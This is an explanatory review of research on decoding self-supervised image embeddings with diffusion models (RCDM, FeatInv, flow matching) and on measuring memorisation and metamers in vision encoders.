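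The embedding influences every stage of the network. A linear layer first reduces its 2,048 numbers to a shorter vector c of 512. In each block of the network, a conditional batch normalisation layer then standardises the internal activations u and rescales and shifts them by amounts that depend on c:

$$u'=\gamma(c)\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta(c)$$

Bordes and colleagues also fed the embedding in through the input that the original model used for class labels, and saw no difference in the results. They used no labels in training and no classifier to steer the samples. The reduction to 512 numbers may be a weak point. If it discards something the encoder kept, that property will vary across samples, and anyone applying the rule will wrongly conclude that the embedding lacks it.

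### The re-encoding test

Samples are evidence about an embedding only if the encoder maps them back to it. To check this, Bordes and colleagues generated samples from the embeddings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and passed them back through the encoder. For each sample, they ranked the validation photographs by how close their embeddings were to the sample's, and the photograph it was generated from should rank first.

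| Encoder (all ResNet-50) | Mean rank of the original | Mean of 1/rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Trained on labels | 5.65 | 0.69 |

SwAV and Barlow Twins are self-supervised methods that, like SimCLR, train on altered copies of photographs. The encoder trained on labels has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69. Any place below first counts for at most one half, so the original came first for between 38% and 69% of samples.

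Bordes and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the encoder's training. Learning from labels pushes the embeddings of a class's images together, whereas self-supervised training pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart. When embeddings are close together, a small error in a sample changes which photograph is nearest. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so a sample with rank 5 or 6 may well lie among other images of the right class. If this explanation is right, the rank partly measures how close together the embeddings are.

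RCDM does less well when judged by the actual distance between embeddings. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) applied RCDM to a label-trained ResNet-50 and decoded 200 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from COCO. The mean squared distance from the target embedding was 277 for RCDM's image, but only 71 for the nearest other photograph in the dataset. For this encoder, an existing photograph usually matched the embedding better than an image generated to match it. Self-supervised encoders may not have this problem, since in Bordes and colleagues' examples with DINO and SimCLR, RCDM's samples were closer to the target than any training image.

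Shirahama and colleagues' own decoder reached 8.6. It needs no training because it guides an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion. At each step it estimates the finished image, encodes that estimate, and uses the gradient of the squared distance between the result and the target embedding to adjust the image. Generating one image takes about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

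A search that follows the encoder's gradients can produce an image whose embedding closely matches the target but that people don't recognise. When Shirahama and colleagues decoded CLIP embeddings, every generated image was closer to its target embedding than the nearest real photograph was, yet raters judged 6.3% of the COCO images and 13.6% of the ImageNet ones unrecognisable. The researchers suspect imperfections in CLIP, but the search itself could be the cause. Their method also keeps the best match from each run, so its images are not random draws from p(x | h), and Bordes and colleagues' rule for interpreting variation doesn't apply to them.

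Even a perfect re-encoding score does not validate the rule. A decoder that drew only red circles for encoder A would score perfectly, since A gives every circle the same code, and the constant red would wrongly look like information in the embedding. The test checks that the samples are compatible with the embedding, but not that they cover all the compatible images.

### Backbone and projector samples

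Bordes and colleagues trained separate RCDMs for the backbones and projectors of four self-supervised networks: DINO, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg. Starting from one photograph of an animal, they drew seven samples from each decoder. The backbone samples barely differed, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same. The projector samples kept the general content but varied much more. In a larger set of projector samples, some changed class.

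Linear probes were 8 to 10 points more accurate on the backbones than on the projectors (72.6% versus 62.9% for Barlow Twins). The gap shows that the class is harder to read from the projector, and the samples suggest that other properties, including the pose and the surroundings, are also less certain there.

Some of the extra variation in samples from DINO's projector may come from its shorter output, which has 256 numbers compared with the backbone's 2,048. In Barlow Twins, the projector's output is longer than the backbone's, at 8,192 numbers. In a test with altered photographs, samples from the Barlow Twins backbone and projector looked much alike, except that the projector was less sensitive to colour. Yet their probe accuracies differed by almost ten points, so the variation visible in samples does not always correspond to probe accuracy.

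Bordes and colleagues decoded the embeddings of the validation photographs on which a linear probe was most and least confident. The samples all showed the original's class when the probe was most confident, but showed several classes when it was least confident.

### Why the discarded projector is the more invariant part

Losses such as SimCLR's act only on the projector's output, so the projector can remove a property such as colour even if the backbone retains it. The backbone only has to supply features from which the projector can compute an invariant output.

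If this is right, the projector's disadvantage should depend on what the training task treats as irrelevant. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes and colleagues tested this by keeping SimCLR's loss but changing which images counted as a matching pair. The backbone did better on ImageNet when a pair was two altered copies of the same image, as is usual, but the projector did much better when a pair was any two images of the same class. Pairing each image with a close neighbour chosen by an already trained encoder narrowed the gap on several tasks without using labels.

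They also trained an RCDM on each layer of the projector. With the usual pairs, samples from the last projector layers no longer preserved the breed of a golden retriever. With class pairs, the breed stayed the same at every layer. This example covers only one dog, but it agrees with the probe results.

The best layer to use is sometimes in the projector rather than the backbone. SimCLR's first projector layer gave better probe accuracy than its backbone on satellite images, on simple rendered scenes, and on ImageNet when only 1% of the labels were available. Invariance increases gradually through the projector, and a little of it helps on some tasks.

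Theorists disagree about whether removing information is the projector's whole function. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) derives bounds on performance on later tasks and concludes that a good projector should filter out information irrelevant to the training objective. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that this can't be the only reason projectors help, because forcing part of the encoder's own output to collapse, without a projector, did not bring the same benefit. It proposes that a projector lets the encoder's embeddings vary in more directions, which makes classes easier to separate.

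The projector also reorganises what it keeps. Two random crops of one photograph can show different things, such as a mug in one and food in the other. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) used a classifier to estimate that this happens in about 15% of crop pairs. A loss that pulls such crops together could teach the network which objects tend to appear together.

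To look for this, they cut objects out of their backgrounds and tested whether an object's embedding was closer to that of an object from the same setting, such as a kitchen, than to those of objects from nine other settings. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. A DINO vision transformer scored 43.5% at the backbone, 50.3% at an inner projector layer and 40.7% at the projector's last layer. The projector can't contain any information about an image that the backbone lacks, but its inner layer made this relationship easier to detect. RCDM samples would not reveal this change, because they depend on what an embedding contains and not on how close it is to other embeddings.

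### Colour and scale survive the training

RCDM provided evidence in 2021 that self-supervised embeddings do not ignore the alterations used in training, but the belief that they do has persisted. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with showing in 2025 that, contrary to this belief, a decoder can turn such embeddings back into accurate images.

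Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph by shifting it vertically, zooming in or out, or removing or distorting its colour, then drew three samples from the embedding of each version. If the encoder ignored an alteration, the samples should have looked like those from the unaltered photograph. Samples from the DINO and SimCLR backbones instead reproduced the new scale, the loss of colour and the new background palette. Both methods train with random crops and colour changes, so the training objective discourages keeping this information, at least at the projector. Samples from DINO's projector still followed the scale but no longer showed whether the input was grey or what colour its background was.

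The backbones were invariant to vertical shifts, but training may have contributed little to this. The ResNet-50 architecture averages the last feature map over all positions, which discards much of the information about location.

Three samples per image are very few, but larger probe experiments support the same conclusion. Rashtchian and colleagues' probe correctly identified 93% of familiar alterations from SimCLR embeddings. The label-trained encoder in the RCDM experiment also preserved scale and background palette, although it constrained the rest of the picture much less than the self-supervised encoders did.

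Samples also helped explain a failed training run. Bordes and colleagues trained VICReg with cropping as the only alteration. A linear probe on the trained network reached 95% accuracy on the training images but only about 20% on validation images. The RCDM samples matched the colours of the originals but not their shapes. The network had apparently learned to match crops by colour, the shortcut that colour distortion is meant to prevent.

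Networks trained with the normal alterations seem to pass through a similar stage. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), a parrot's embedding decoded into images of vehicles with the parrot's colours. After five epochs, the shapes were clearer.

### Adversarial images seen through the decoder

An adversarial image contains a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier mislabel it. Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog to make a classifier label it a lion. They used the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers each colour value by the same small amount ε, whichever favours the wrong class.

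With the label-trained encoder, a change to the dog image too small to notice was enough to make RCDM generate lions. With the SimCLR and SwAV encoders, each followed by a linear classifier, RCDM still generated dogs until the change became visible. The classifier sometimes predicted another breed.

The lions show that the attack changed the label-trained encoder's embedding, not just the final classifier's output. The experiment is weak evidence of robustness because it covers only a handful of images and a simple one-step attack. Stronger attacks that take many small steps might also succeed against the self-supervised encoders. RCDM was also trained only on embeddings of ordinary photographs, so the images it generates from an attacked image's embedding may be unreliable.

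### Removing a dog and keeping its clothes

Bordes and colleagues also edited embeddings. They took a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, found the photographs with the most similar SimCLR embeddings, and identified the dimensions that were most often non-zero in those embeddings. Only one of the dogs in these photographs wore clothes. When they set these dimensions to zero in the original embedding and decoded the result, the images showed various clothes but no dog. When they instead copied the values of these dimensions from the embedding of an unclothed dog, RCDM generated images of that dog wearing clothes.

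For another dog, masking the common dimensions removed the background and kept the animal. Masking the least common ones changed the breed but kept the background. What an edit removes therefore depends on what the neighbours share. The procedure has no control that zeroes the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, the kind of check Elazar and colleagues used when deleting directions from BERT. The masked vector may also be unlike the embedding of any real photograph, in which case the decoder has to extrapolate.

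Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use such edits to study what a classifier relies on. They trace their diffusion decoder for frozen image embeddings to unCLIP, an image generator that decodes CLIP embeddings. Their method moves an embedding z along a single direction v, so that $z'=z+\delta v$, and limits the distance δ to the range seen in real data. It decodes z' into an image, keeping the rest of the picture as close to the original as it can, then runs the actual classifier on the new image.

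In one example, a linear probe on DINOv3 distinguished freight cars from passenger cars. Changing a direction associated with railway tracks flipped the probe's classification 40 times, so the probe was partly relying on the tracks. The direction had been automatically named "tracks", but the decoded pictures showed that it represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. After the team corrected the probe for this shortcut, its average accuracy across groups of images with and without such tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. A decoder can change more than the intended feature, so the method counts a flip only when re-encoding the decoded image shows that the intended component changed.

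### How far to trust the samples

A decoder's failure can look like missing information in the embedding. Bordes and colleagues gave their DINO encoder colour-coded segmentation masks of street scenes, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. An RCDM trained on ImageNet reconstructed the masks badly. A second RCDM, trained on such masks with the encoder unchanged, reconstructed them almost exactly, so the embedding did contain the layout. Variation across samples is therefore weak evidence that the embedding of an unusual image lacks information, unless the decoder was trained on similar images.

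Comparisons between encoders have a related weakness. Every encoder and layer needs its own decoder, so differences between two sets of samples can come from the decoders as well as the embeddings. If one decoder is trained less well, its encoder will seem to retain less information. The re-encoding test reduces this concern somewhat for the self-supervised backbones, which all scored close to 1, but much less for comparing them with the label-trained encoder. Shirahama and colleagues' result is another reason to be cautious about that comparison, because the RCDM images they measured for a label-trained encoder were far from their target embeddings.

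Most of the evidence is also visual. A few photographs, with three to nine samples each, are enough to show that a backbone can retain a background's colour, but not how often it does. Measuring that would require many photographs and a way to score the property in each sample, which means using the labels or classifiers that the method was meant to avoid.

Other teams have nevertheless adopted the rule. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, a network that predicts the representation of a hidden part of an image from the visible part. Its designers trained an RCDM on the average of the predicted vectors across positions. The samples consistently showed the right object part, such as the back of a bird, in the right pose, while details and background varied. The designers concluded that the prediction discards those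 details. But the decoder received only the average, so the full grid of predictions may contain details that averaging removed.

### Decoding the whole feature map with FeatInv

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) decode the grid of features that a network produces just before it averages over positions. For a ResNet-50, this grid has 7 × 7 × 2,048 numbers, 49 times as many as the pooled vector. They enlarge the grid to the resolution of a pretrained diffusion model's internal maps and feed it into the model through a ControlNet. The ControlNet is a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model, and its outputs are added to those of the frozen original. The weights of the layers connecting the two start at zero, so the copy has no effect on the generated images when training begins.

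They decoded 10,000 ImageNet photographs from each of three label-trained networks. The table below gives the median cosine similarity between original and re-encoded features, and the share of samples for which the network's top prediction matched the original's. For comparison, they trained decoders of the same design on the pooled vectors.

| Network | Similarity, full grid | Same prediction, full grid | Similarity, pooled | Same prediction, pooled |
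| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

Neukirch and colleagues conclude that pooled features are too coarse for this kind of analysis. Pooling does discard positions, and the similarity score is lower when a decoder puts a feature in the wrong place. But this can't explain why only 18% to 23% of predictions match. The final classifier in all three networks uses only the pooled vector, so that vector determines the prediction, and a perfect decoder would match it every time. The low match rate must therefore reflect a poor decoder, and someone who applied the constant-versus-varying rule to these samples would wrongly conclude that the vectors do not encode the class.

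The decoder for the full grid is much better, and a network other than the one that supplied the features can also classify its images. When SwinV2 classified images decoded from ConvNeXt features, 80% of its top predictions agreed with the original, about the same as for images decoded from its own features. The decoded images evidently contain recognisable objects rather than patterns that only one network can classify.

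Images from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 also reproduced colours and textures more accurately than those from ResNet-50. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the feature spaces of newer and older networks. The newer networks also took larger input images and were trained on a larger dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that their architecture is responsible.

As with RCDM, every network and layer needs a new decoder. Training each of these three took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics cards.

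### An uncertainty map from flow matching

A few samples give only an imprecise estimate of variation. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, November 2026) instead predicts how much each part of the image could vary. A regression decoder first predicts the average image μ(f) for a grid of features f, working on Stable Diffusion's compressed image code, or latent, rather than on pixels. A second network then predicts a covariance matrix Σ(f), which describes how far the true latents tend to lie from that average and which of their values vary together.

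Encoder A's circle shows why both parts of the covariance are useful. Its average pixel value is purple, with red and blue both at 0.5, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Black and bright magenta would also fit these numbers. But the covariance between red and blue is −0.25, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount, and only colors on the line from red to blue are possible.

A full covariance matrix for a real image would be far too large. The method writes it as $\Sigma=AA^\top$ and lets A link only nearby positions. The standard deviation of the kth latent value is then

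$$\sigma_k=\sqrt{\sum_j A_{kj}^2}$$

Laid out in the shape of the latent, these values form an uncertainty map. To draw an image, the method starts from $z_0=\mu(f)+A\varepsilon$, with fresh Gaussian noise ε, and uses flow matching to turn this rough guess into a realistic image. In training, a network sees points on the straight line from $z_0$ to the true latent $z_1$,

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z_1$$

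and learns to predict the direction $z_1-z_0$, given the features and the uncertainty map. At generation time, following the predicted direction in small steps leads from the rough guess to one possible image.

The map gives a more exact form of "what varies", but it inherits the main weakness of regression. If μ(f) differs from the true average μ*(f), the covariance that best fits the errors is

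$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1\mid f)+(\mu^*-\mu)(\mu^*-\mu)^\top$$

The extra term comes from the decoder, so a region can look uncertain because the regression network predicted it poorly, even when the features determine it exactly.

Perera and colleagues trained their method on about 68,000 ImageNet images at 512 by 512 pixels. They compared it with FeatInv and FIA-Flow, a recent method that returns one image per set of features, after retraining both in the same setting. The distance column gives the cosine distance between original and re-encoded features. CLIP agreement is the share of reconstructions that CLIP classifies the same way as the original.

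| Encoder | Decoder | PSNR, dB (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Re-encoding distance (lower is better) | CLIP agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | Perera and colleagues | 20.57 | 0.193 | 0.041 | 79.7% |
| DINOv3 | FIA-Flow | 21.35 | 0.218 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| DINOv3 | FeatInv | 15.75 | 0.375 | 0.063 | 72.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Perera and colleagues | 20.20 | 0.197 | 0.282 | 79.3% |
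| SigLIP 2 | FIA-Flow | 21.01 | 0.213 | 0.282 | 76.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | FeatInv | 14.50 | 0.391 | 0.350 | 70.7% |

Switching decoders for a given encoder changes the results far more than switching between the two encoders with the best decoder. FeatInv's squared error on DINOv3 features is about three times that of the new method. Comparing DINOv3 decoded by one method with SigLIP 2 decoded by another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the decoders.

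The re-encoding distance is almost seven times larger for SigLIP 2 than for DINOv3, although the images are about equally good by the other measures. Cosine distances depend on how each encoder spreads out its features, so they are useful for comparing decoders for the same encoder, but not for comparing different encoders. A Swin transformer in the same study had both the largest distance, 0.591, and the highest CLIP agreement, 81.4%.

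Squared error gives a rough check on whether the samples vary enough. A random draw has twice the squared error of the best average image, so a perfect sampler's PSNR should be 3 dB lower than that image's. For ConvNeXt, the method's samples scored 20.78 dB, and a one-step version that approximates the average scored 21.87 dB, only 1.1 dB higher. Either the samples vary too little, which would make the features seem to determine more than they do, or the one-step image has a much larger error than the best average image. The second explanation is quite possible, since the method averages latents rather than pixels.

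The same study found that heavily compressing ConvNeXt's features, as a device might before sending them to a server, removed much of what a decoder could recover about the picture but barely changed classification accuracy. Heavy JPEG compression of the features lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, from 86.4%. But with a decoder trained on the compressed features, PSNR fell from 20.78 to 16.78 dB, which means the squared error became about two and a half times as large. An off-the-shelf segmentation model's score on the decoded images fell from 65.9% to 37.7%.

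## Memorisation tests: recovering an object from its background

An embedding can contain information that is missing from the encoder's input. If a training photograph shows a black swan on a lake, one random crop may contain the swan and another only water. Self-supervised training often makes the embeddings of such crops similar, so after enough repetitions the crop of water may have an embedding close to those of black swans. The information about the swan must then come from the encoder's weights, which training on that photograph helped to set.

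Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, tested whether this happens and named it déjà vu memorisation.

### Separating memory from correlation

Inferring a swan from water doesn't prove that the encoder remembers a photograph. Water birds often appear on water, so an encoder that never saw this photograph might make the same guess. Meehan and colleagues attribute an association to correlation if other networks, trained on similar data without that photograph, would probably make it too. Otherwise they attribute it to memorisation. Their test applies this definition directly:

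1. Train two networks in the same way on two sets of ImageNet photographs, A and B. Every photograph used in the test belongs to only one of the sets.
2. Set aside 500,000 other labelled ImageNet photographs, the public set, which neither network sees in training.
3. From a test photograph in A, cut the largest crop that avoids the boxes people have drawn around its labelled objects. Skip the photograph if this crop is smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.
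4. Embed the crop and the whole public set with network A. Find the 100 public photographs whose embeddings are closest to the crop's, and take their most common label as the guess.
5. Do the same with network B, which has never seen the test photograph.
6. Compare the two networks' accuracy over many photographs, then swap their roles and average the results.

Both networks get the same crop and the same public set. Chance differences between training runs can still change the guess for a single photograph, but they should largely cancel out in the average.

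One test photograph showed a dam, but its background crop contained only water. In the network that had trained on the photograph, the crop's nearest neighbours were all dams. In the other network, they were various things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines. The test counts this case as memorisation. For another dam, the crop included part of a concrete structure, and the nearest neighbours in both networks were dams, which the test counts as correlation.

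The summary measure, the déjà vu score, uses the fact that some guesses are more confident than others. Confidence is high when the 100 neighbours mostly share a label. For a chosen percentage p,

$$\text{score}_p=\text{acc}_A(\text{A's most confident } p\%)-\text{acc}_B(\text{B's most confident } p\%)$$

Meehan and colleagues mostly use p = 20. They select each network's most confident crops separately, so the two accuracies can come from different photographs.

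### How much VICReg memorised

Most of the experiments used VICReg with a ResNet-101 backbone. Random guessing among ImageNet's classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Network B did far better through correlation alone, since a crop of a basketball player, for example, makes a basketball likely. Network A was much more accurate than network B, and on its most confident 1% of crops it inferred the right label nearly 95% of the time. The evidence for memory is the gap between the networks, not the 95% figure, because some of those labels would have been easy to guess anyway.

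A network trained on labels with the same augmentations had a much smaller gap. This is surprising because its training explicitly linked random crops to the photograph's label, whereas VICReg's training used no labels.

To estimate how many photographs were affected, Meehan and colleagues counted those that only one network got right. After 1,000 epochs, network A alone was correct on more than 15% of the photographs, and network B alone on less than 5%. Because B wasn't trained on these photographs, they treat its share as chance, subtract it from A's, and conclude that VICReg memorised at least 10% of its training set. Subtracting B's overall accuracy from A's gives the same result, because photographs that both or neither got right don't affect the difference.

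The estimate covers only the class label, so it misses photographs for which the network memorised the object's colour or position but not its class. It also assumes that photographs with bounding boxes and large enough backgrounds are typical of the rest. It applies to the projector's output, which users normally discard.

### What the linear probe misses

The usual sign of overfitting is the probe's train-test gap, which is its accuracy on training images minus its accuracy on held-out images. This gap was a poor indicator of déjà vu memorisation.

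| Change | Déjà vu score | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VICReg, 250 to 1,000 epochs | From under 10% to over 30% | Train-test gap moves by only a few points |
| VICReg, 100,000 to 500,000 training images | Almost unchanged | Train-test gap falls by more than half |
| VICReg, larger invariance weight | Falls sharply | Validation accuracy almost unchanged |
| SimCLR compared with Barlow Twins | 10.0% and over 30% | Backbone accuracy about a point apart |

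A likely reason is that the probe gets whole photographs. When the swan is in view, the encoder doesn't need to remember it.

The invariance weight controls how strongly VICReg's loss pulls the embeddings of two crops together. Raising it above the recommended value of 25 reduced memorisation, although a stronger pull might be expected to increase it. SimCLR's temperature, the constant τ in its loss, also affected memorisation, which was highest in a narrow band of values. Meehan and colleagues do not claim to know why. Two settings can give equally accurate probes even though one causes far more memorisation, so someone choosing settings by probe accuracy could pick the worse one without noticing.

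Larger networks memorised more. Fine-tuning a VICReg network on labels lowered the score at first, but it began to rise after about five epochs and had almost returned to its original level by 20 epochs.

Measured memorisation depends heavily on the layer. In VICReg, nearly all of it was in the last two layers of the projector, and the backbone's score was close to zero. The projector has its own weights, which can store associations from training. The backbone may still hold memorised information, because a nearest-neighbour test can miss information that a probe would find. SimCLR's backbone scored about as high as its projector, and it still found dams from crops of plain water. Discarding the projector therefore doesn't reliably remove memorised information.

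Anyone using this test to extract private information would also need the background of the training photograph. Meehan and colleagues acknowledge that exact pixels are harder to obtain than, for example, the opening words of a text used to train a language model. They present the work as evidence of memorisation rather than a full account of the privacy risk.

### The badgers and the image decoder

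ImageNet has a single class for badgers, but the neighbours sometimes matched the species in the training photograph. The network trained on the photographs used only the background to find European badgers for two photographs of European badgers and American badgers for two of American badgers. The other network did not match the species in either case. In another example, crops of sky or water returned aircraft carriers seen from the same side as the ship in the original photograph.

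These details can't come from the class labels, because the labels don't distinguish the species and VICReg trains without them. But Meehan and colleagues chose the examples by hand, looking through the 40 most confident photographs in a class for a visible difference and then picking two of each kind. The badger examples therefore show that an encoder can remember something more specific than a class, but not how often it does.

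The study's most striking picture is of a black swan, apparently reconstructed from a patch of water. Meehan and colleagues used the projector to find the five public photographs nearest to the water crop, then averaged their backbone embeddings. They decoded the average with RCDM, the diffusion decoder described in the previous section. The decoder never received the embedding of the water, so the picture shows what the five photographs have in common, and any resemblance to the original swan depends on how well they match it.

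The decoder, RCDM, had trained only on the public set, so it couldn't have memorised the swan photograph. The 95%, the déjà vu score and the 10% estimate all come from the labels of public neighbours and don't depend on RCDM. The badger species is also visible in the neighbouring photographs without any decoding. RCDM added an illustration that combines several neighbours in one image.

### Testing an encoder without training a second one

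The two-network test is impractical for published encoders. Many were trained on all of ImageNet, which leaves too few photographs to train a comparable second network, and retraining the largest models is too expensive. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced network B with a simpler model that predicts the object from its background. One version is an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier trained on background crops. Another detects objects in the crop and uses naive Bayes, a simple statistical rule, to predict the class from how often each detected object occurs with each class.

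For VICReg and Barlow Twins, the ResNet-50 version found about as much memorisation overall as the two-network test, and DINO again memorised much less. The naive Bayes version gave lower memorisation scores when it used more of the detected objects, because it then predicted the labels better. This shows how much the result depends on the reference model. A weak model misses correlations, which the test then counts as memorisation.

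The reference models also agreed on only about 40% of photographs, even though their average accuracy was similar. The test can therefore estimate how much an encoder memorises, but its result for any single photograph is much less reliable.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied the test to published versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO and found memorisation in all three, but less than in versions trained on 300,000 images. They suggest that the larger training set helped the published encoders generalise. That seems plausible, although Meehan and colleagues saw almost no effect of training-set size between 100,000 and 500,000 images. The comparison is also complicated because the published encoders had trained on all of ImageNet, including the photographs used for the neighbour lookup, so these were no longer unseen.

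### From backgrounds to captions

CLIP-style models learn from images paired with captions, so the test for them uses the caption instead of the background. In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) ask which objects in a training image a model can recover from the image's caption. They embed the caption, find the public images with the closest embeddings, and use an object detector to list what those images contain. They then compare the list with the objects in the training image. As before, the baseline is a second model that was not trained on that image and caption.

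The main measure is the share of training pairs for which the first model's list is more precise than the second's, minus the share for which it is less precise. Without memorisation, it should be about zero. For models trained on 10 million pairs, it was 9.1%. The effect shrank as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs but did not disappear, and a small number of pairs showed far stronger memorisation than the rest.

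These models made 200 passes through their training data, which probably increased memorisation. OpenCLIP, the software used to train them, normally makes 32. Stopping after 20 passes lowered the measure, though not to zero, and made the model less accurate. Hiding a random 30% of each caption during training worked better, reducing the measure from 9.1% to 3.4% while accuracy on ImageNet without task-specific training fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%.

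Kokhlikyan and colleagues also made this test easier to run by replacing the second model with a text encoder that finds public images with similar captions. One of their most memorised examples has the caption "Floating lunch in pool at Phuket". CLIP's neighbours contained 25 of the 37 objects in the training image, while the text encoder's contained none. But only 16% of the objects in CLIP's neighbours were in the training image, so someone without access to that image could not have picked out the 25 correct objects from roughly 150.

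The one-model test can also overestimate memorisation. With 10 neighbours and the 10 most likely objects, it gave 6.8%, compared with 5.5% for the two-model test. With 100 neighbours and all objects, it gave 21.8%, compared with 5.4%. A published CLIP model trained on 15 million pairs scored 7.1% under the first settings. Published vision-language models therefore appear to memorise too, but the exact percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the test settings.

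### Measuring memorisation without labels

The déjà vu test requires labelled objects, and the image version also relies on cropping. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, proposed a score called SSLMem that needs neither. It compares a network f, trained on image x, with a network g, trained without it. If x′ and x″ are two randomly altered copies of x, and d is the distance between two embeddings, the score is

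$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[d(g(x'),g(x''))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big]$$

The score is positive when training on x has made the embeddings of its copies more alike. To save computation, Wang and colleagues test thousands of images with one pair of networks. For a masked autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the score averaged 0.307 on images that only f had seen and almost exactly zero on images that both networks had seen. It should also have been near zero on images that neither had seen, but it averaged 0.10, so part of the 0.307 may not be memorisation.

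SSLMem confirms one of the earlier findings. The score kept rising after both the training loss and the probe accuracy had levelled off. But the two tests don't rank encoders the same way, as these ImageNet results from Wang and colleagues show:

| Encoder | Images memorised, déjà vu test | Mean SSLMem score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAE | 21.3% | 0.271 |
| VICReg | 20.6% | 0.311 |
| DINO | 20.1% | 0.309 |

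MAE ranks first on one measure and last on the other. The déjà vu results are nearly equal here, whereas Meehan and colleagues found far more memorisation in VICReg than in DINO. The tests measure different things. SSLMem detects that training on an image made its embedding more stable, but a more stable embedding doesn't mean that anyone could recover a missing object from its background.

Wang and colleagues also argue that memorisation is useful. Removing the 20,000 most memorised images from an ImageNet training set lowered probe accuracy from 69.9% to 66.5%, while removing 20,000 random ones lowered it to 67.6%. This 1.1-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs, though other datasets showed the same pattern. The most memorised images also tend to be unusual, so accuracy may have dropped because the training data was less varied rather than because the model memorised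 less.

*Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect for CLIP, where removing memorised examples from training improved the model. It measured memorisation by comparing how well a model matches an image with its caption when the pair was in its training data and when it was not. Pairs with wrong captions had the highest memorisation scores, averaging 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs in the same model. The difference in effect may arise because a wrong caption teaches the model a false association, whereas an unusual photograph still shows something real.

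The text encoder contributed more to this memorisation than the image encoder, which is consistent with the success of hiding parts of captions. *MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to models that also learn from audio and video. Memorisation was again highest in examples whose parts did not belong together, such as a video with an unrelated soundtrack and caption. Adding noise to the most memorised examples during training, or fine-tuning without them afterwards, reduced memorisation by up to 20% and improved performance on other tasks.

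## Human perception tests: images a model treats as the same

Memorisation is one reason an encoder may give very different images similar embeddings. A more general reason is that encoders ignore some differences between their inputs. Different images that produce the same response in a system are called metamers, a term from colour vision. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both stimulate the eye's colour receptors in the same way.

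Any encoder that shortens its input must have metamers. A ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image to 2,048 numbers, so to a first approximation, small changes to the pixels in at least 148,480 independent directions leave the embedding unchanged. The important question is whether people also see the resulting images as the same thing. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested this for networks that process images and sound.

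### Making a metamer from noise

1. Choose a photograph and a stage of the network, and record the activations A at that stage.
2. Start a new image as random noise around mid-grey.
3. Run the new image through the network, record its activations A′ at the same stage, and compute the error ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Adjust the pixels slightly to reduce the error, keeping the network's weights fixed. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 24,000 rounds.

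In their early inversions, Mahendran and Vedaldi used a similar search but penalized abrupt changes between pixels. Feather and colleagues left out such penalties because they make images look more natural and can hide what the network ignores.

If two images produce the same activations at one stage of a network, they also do so at every later stage, since the later stages receive only that stage's output, and the network assigns both images to the same class. A metamer's activations never match the photograph's perfectly, so the team used a metamer only if the two sets of activations agreed better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network gave both images the same label. The correlation between the two sets was typically close to 1.

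### What people recognised

Participants named the object in each image instead of comparing the image with the original. A network trained only to recognise objects doesn't need to represent every visible detail, so it would be unfair to require its metamers to look the same as photographs to people. But if the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should still be able to name the objects in its metamers.

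The test used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, chairs and trucks. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. About 20 people took part in each experiment, and each saw only one version of any photograph. In an earlier laboratory version, people named 89% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

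The team first tested ten networks, five trained on ImageNet's labels and five on larger datasets. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers at those stages showed no reliable pattern of mistaking one category for another.

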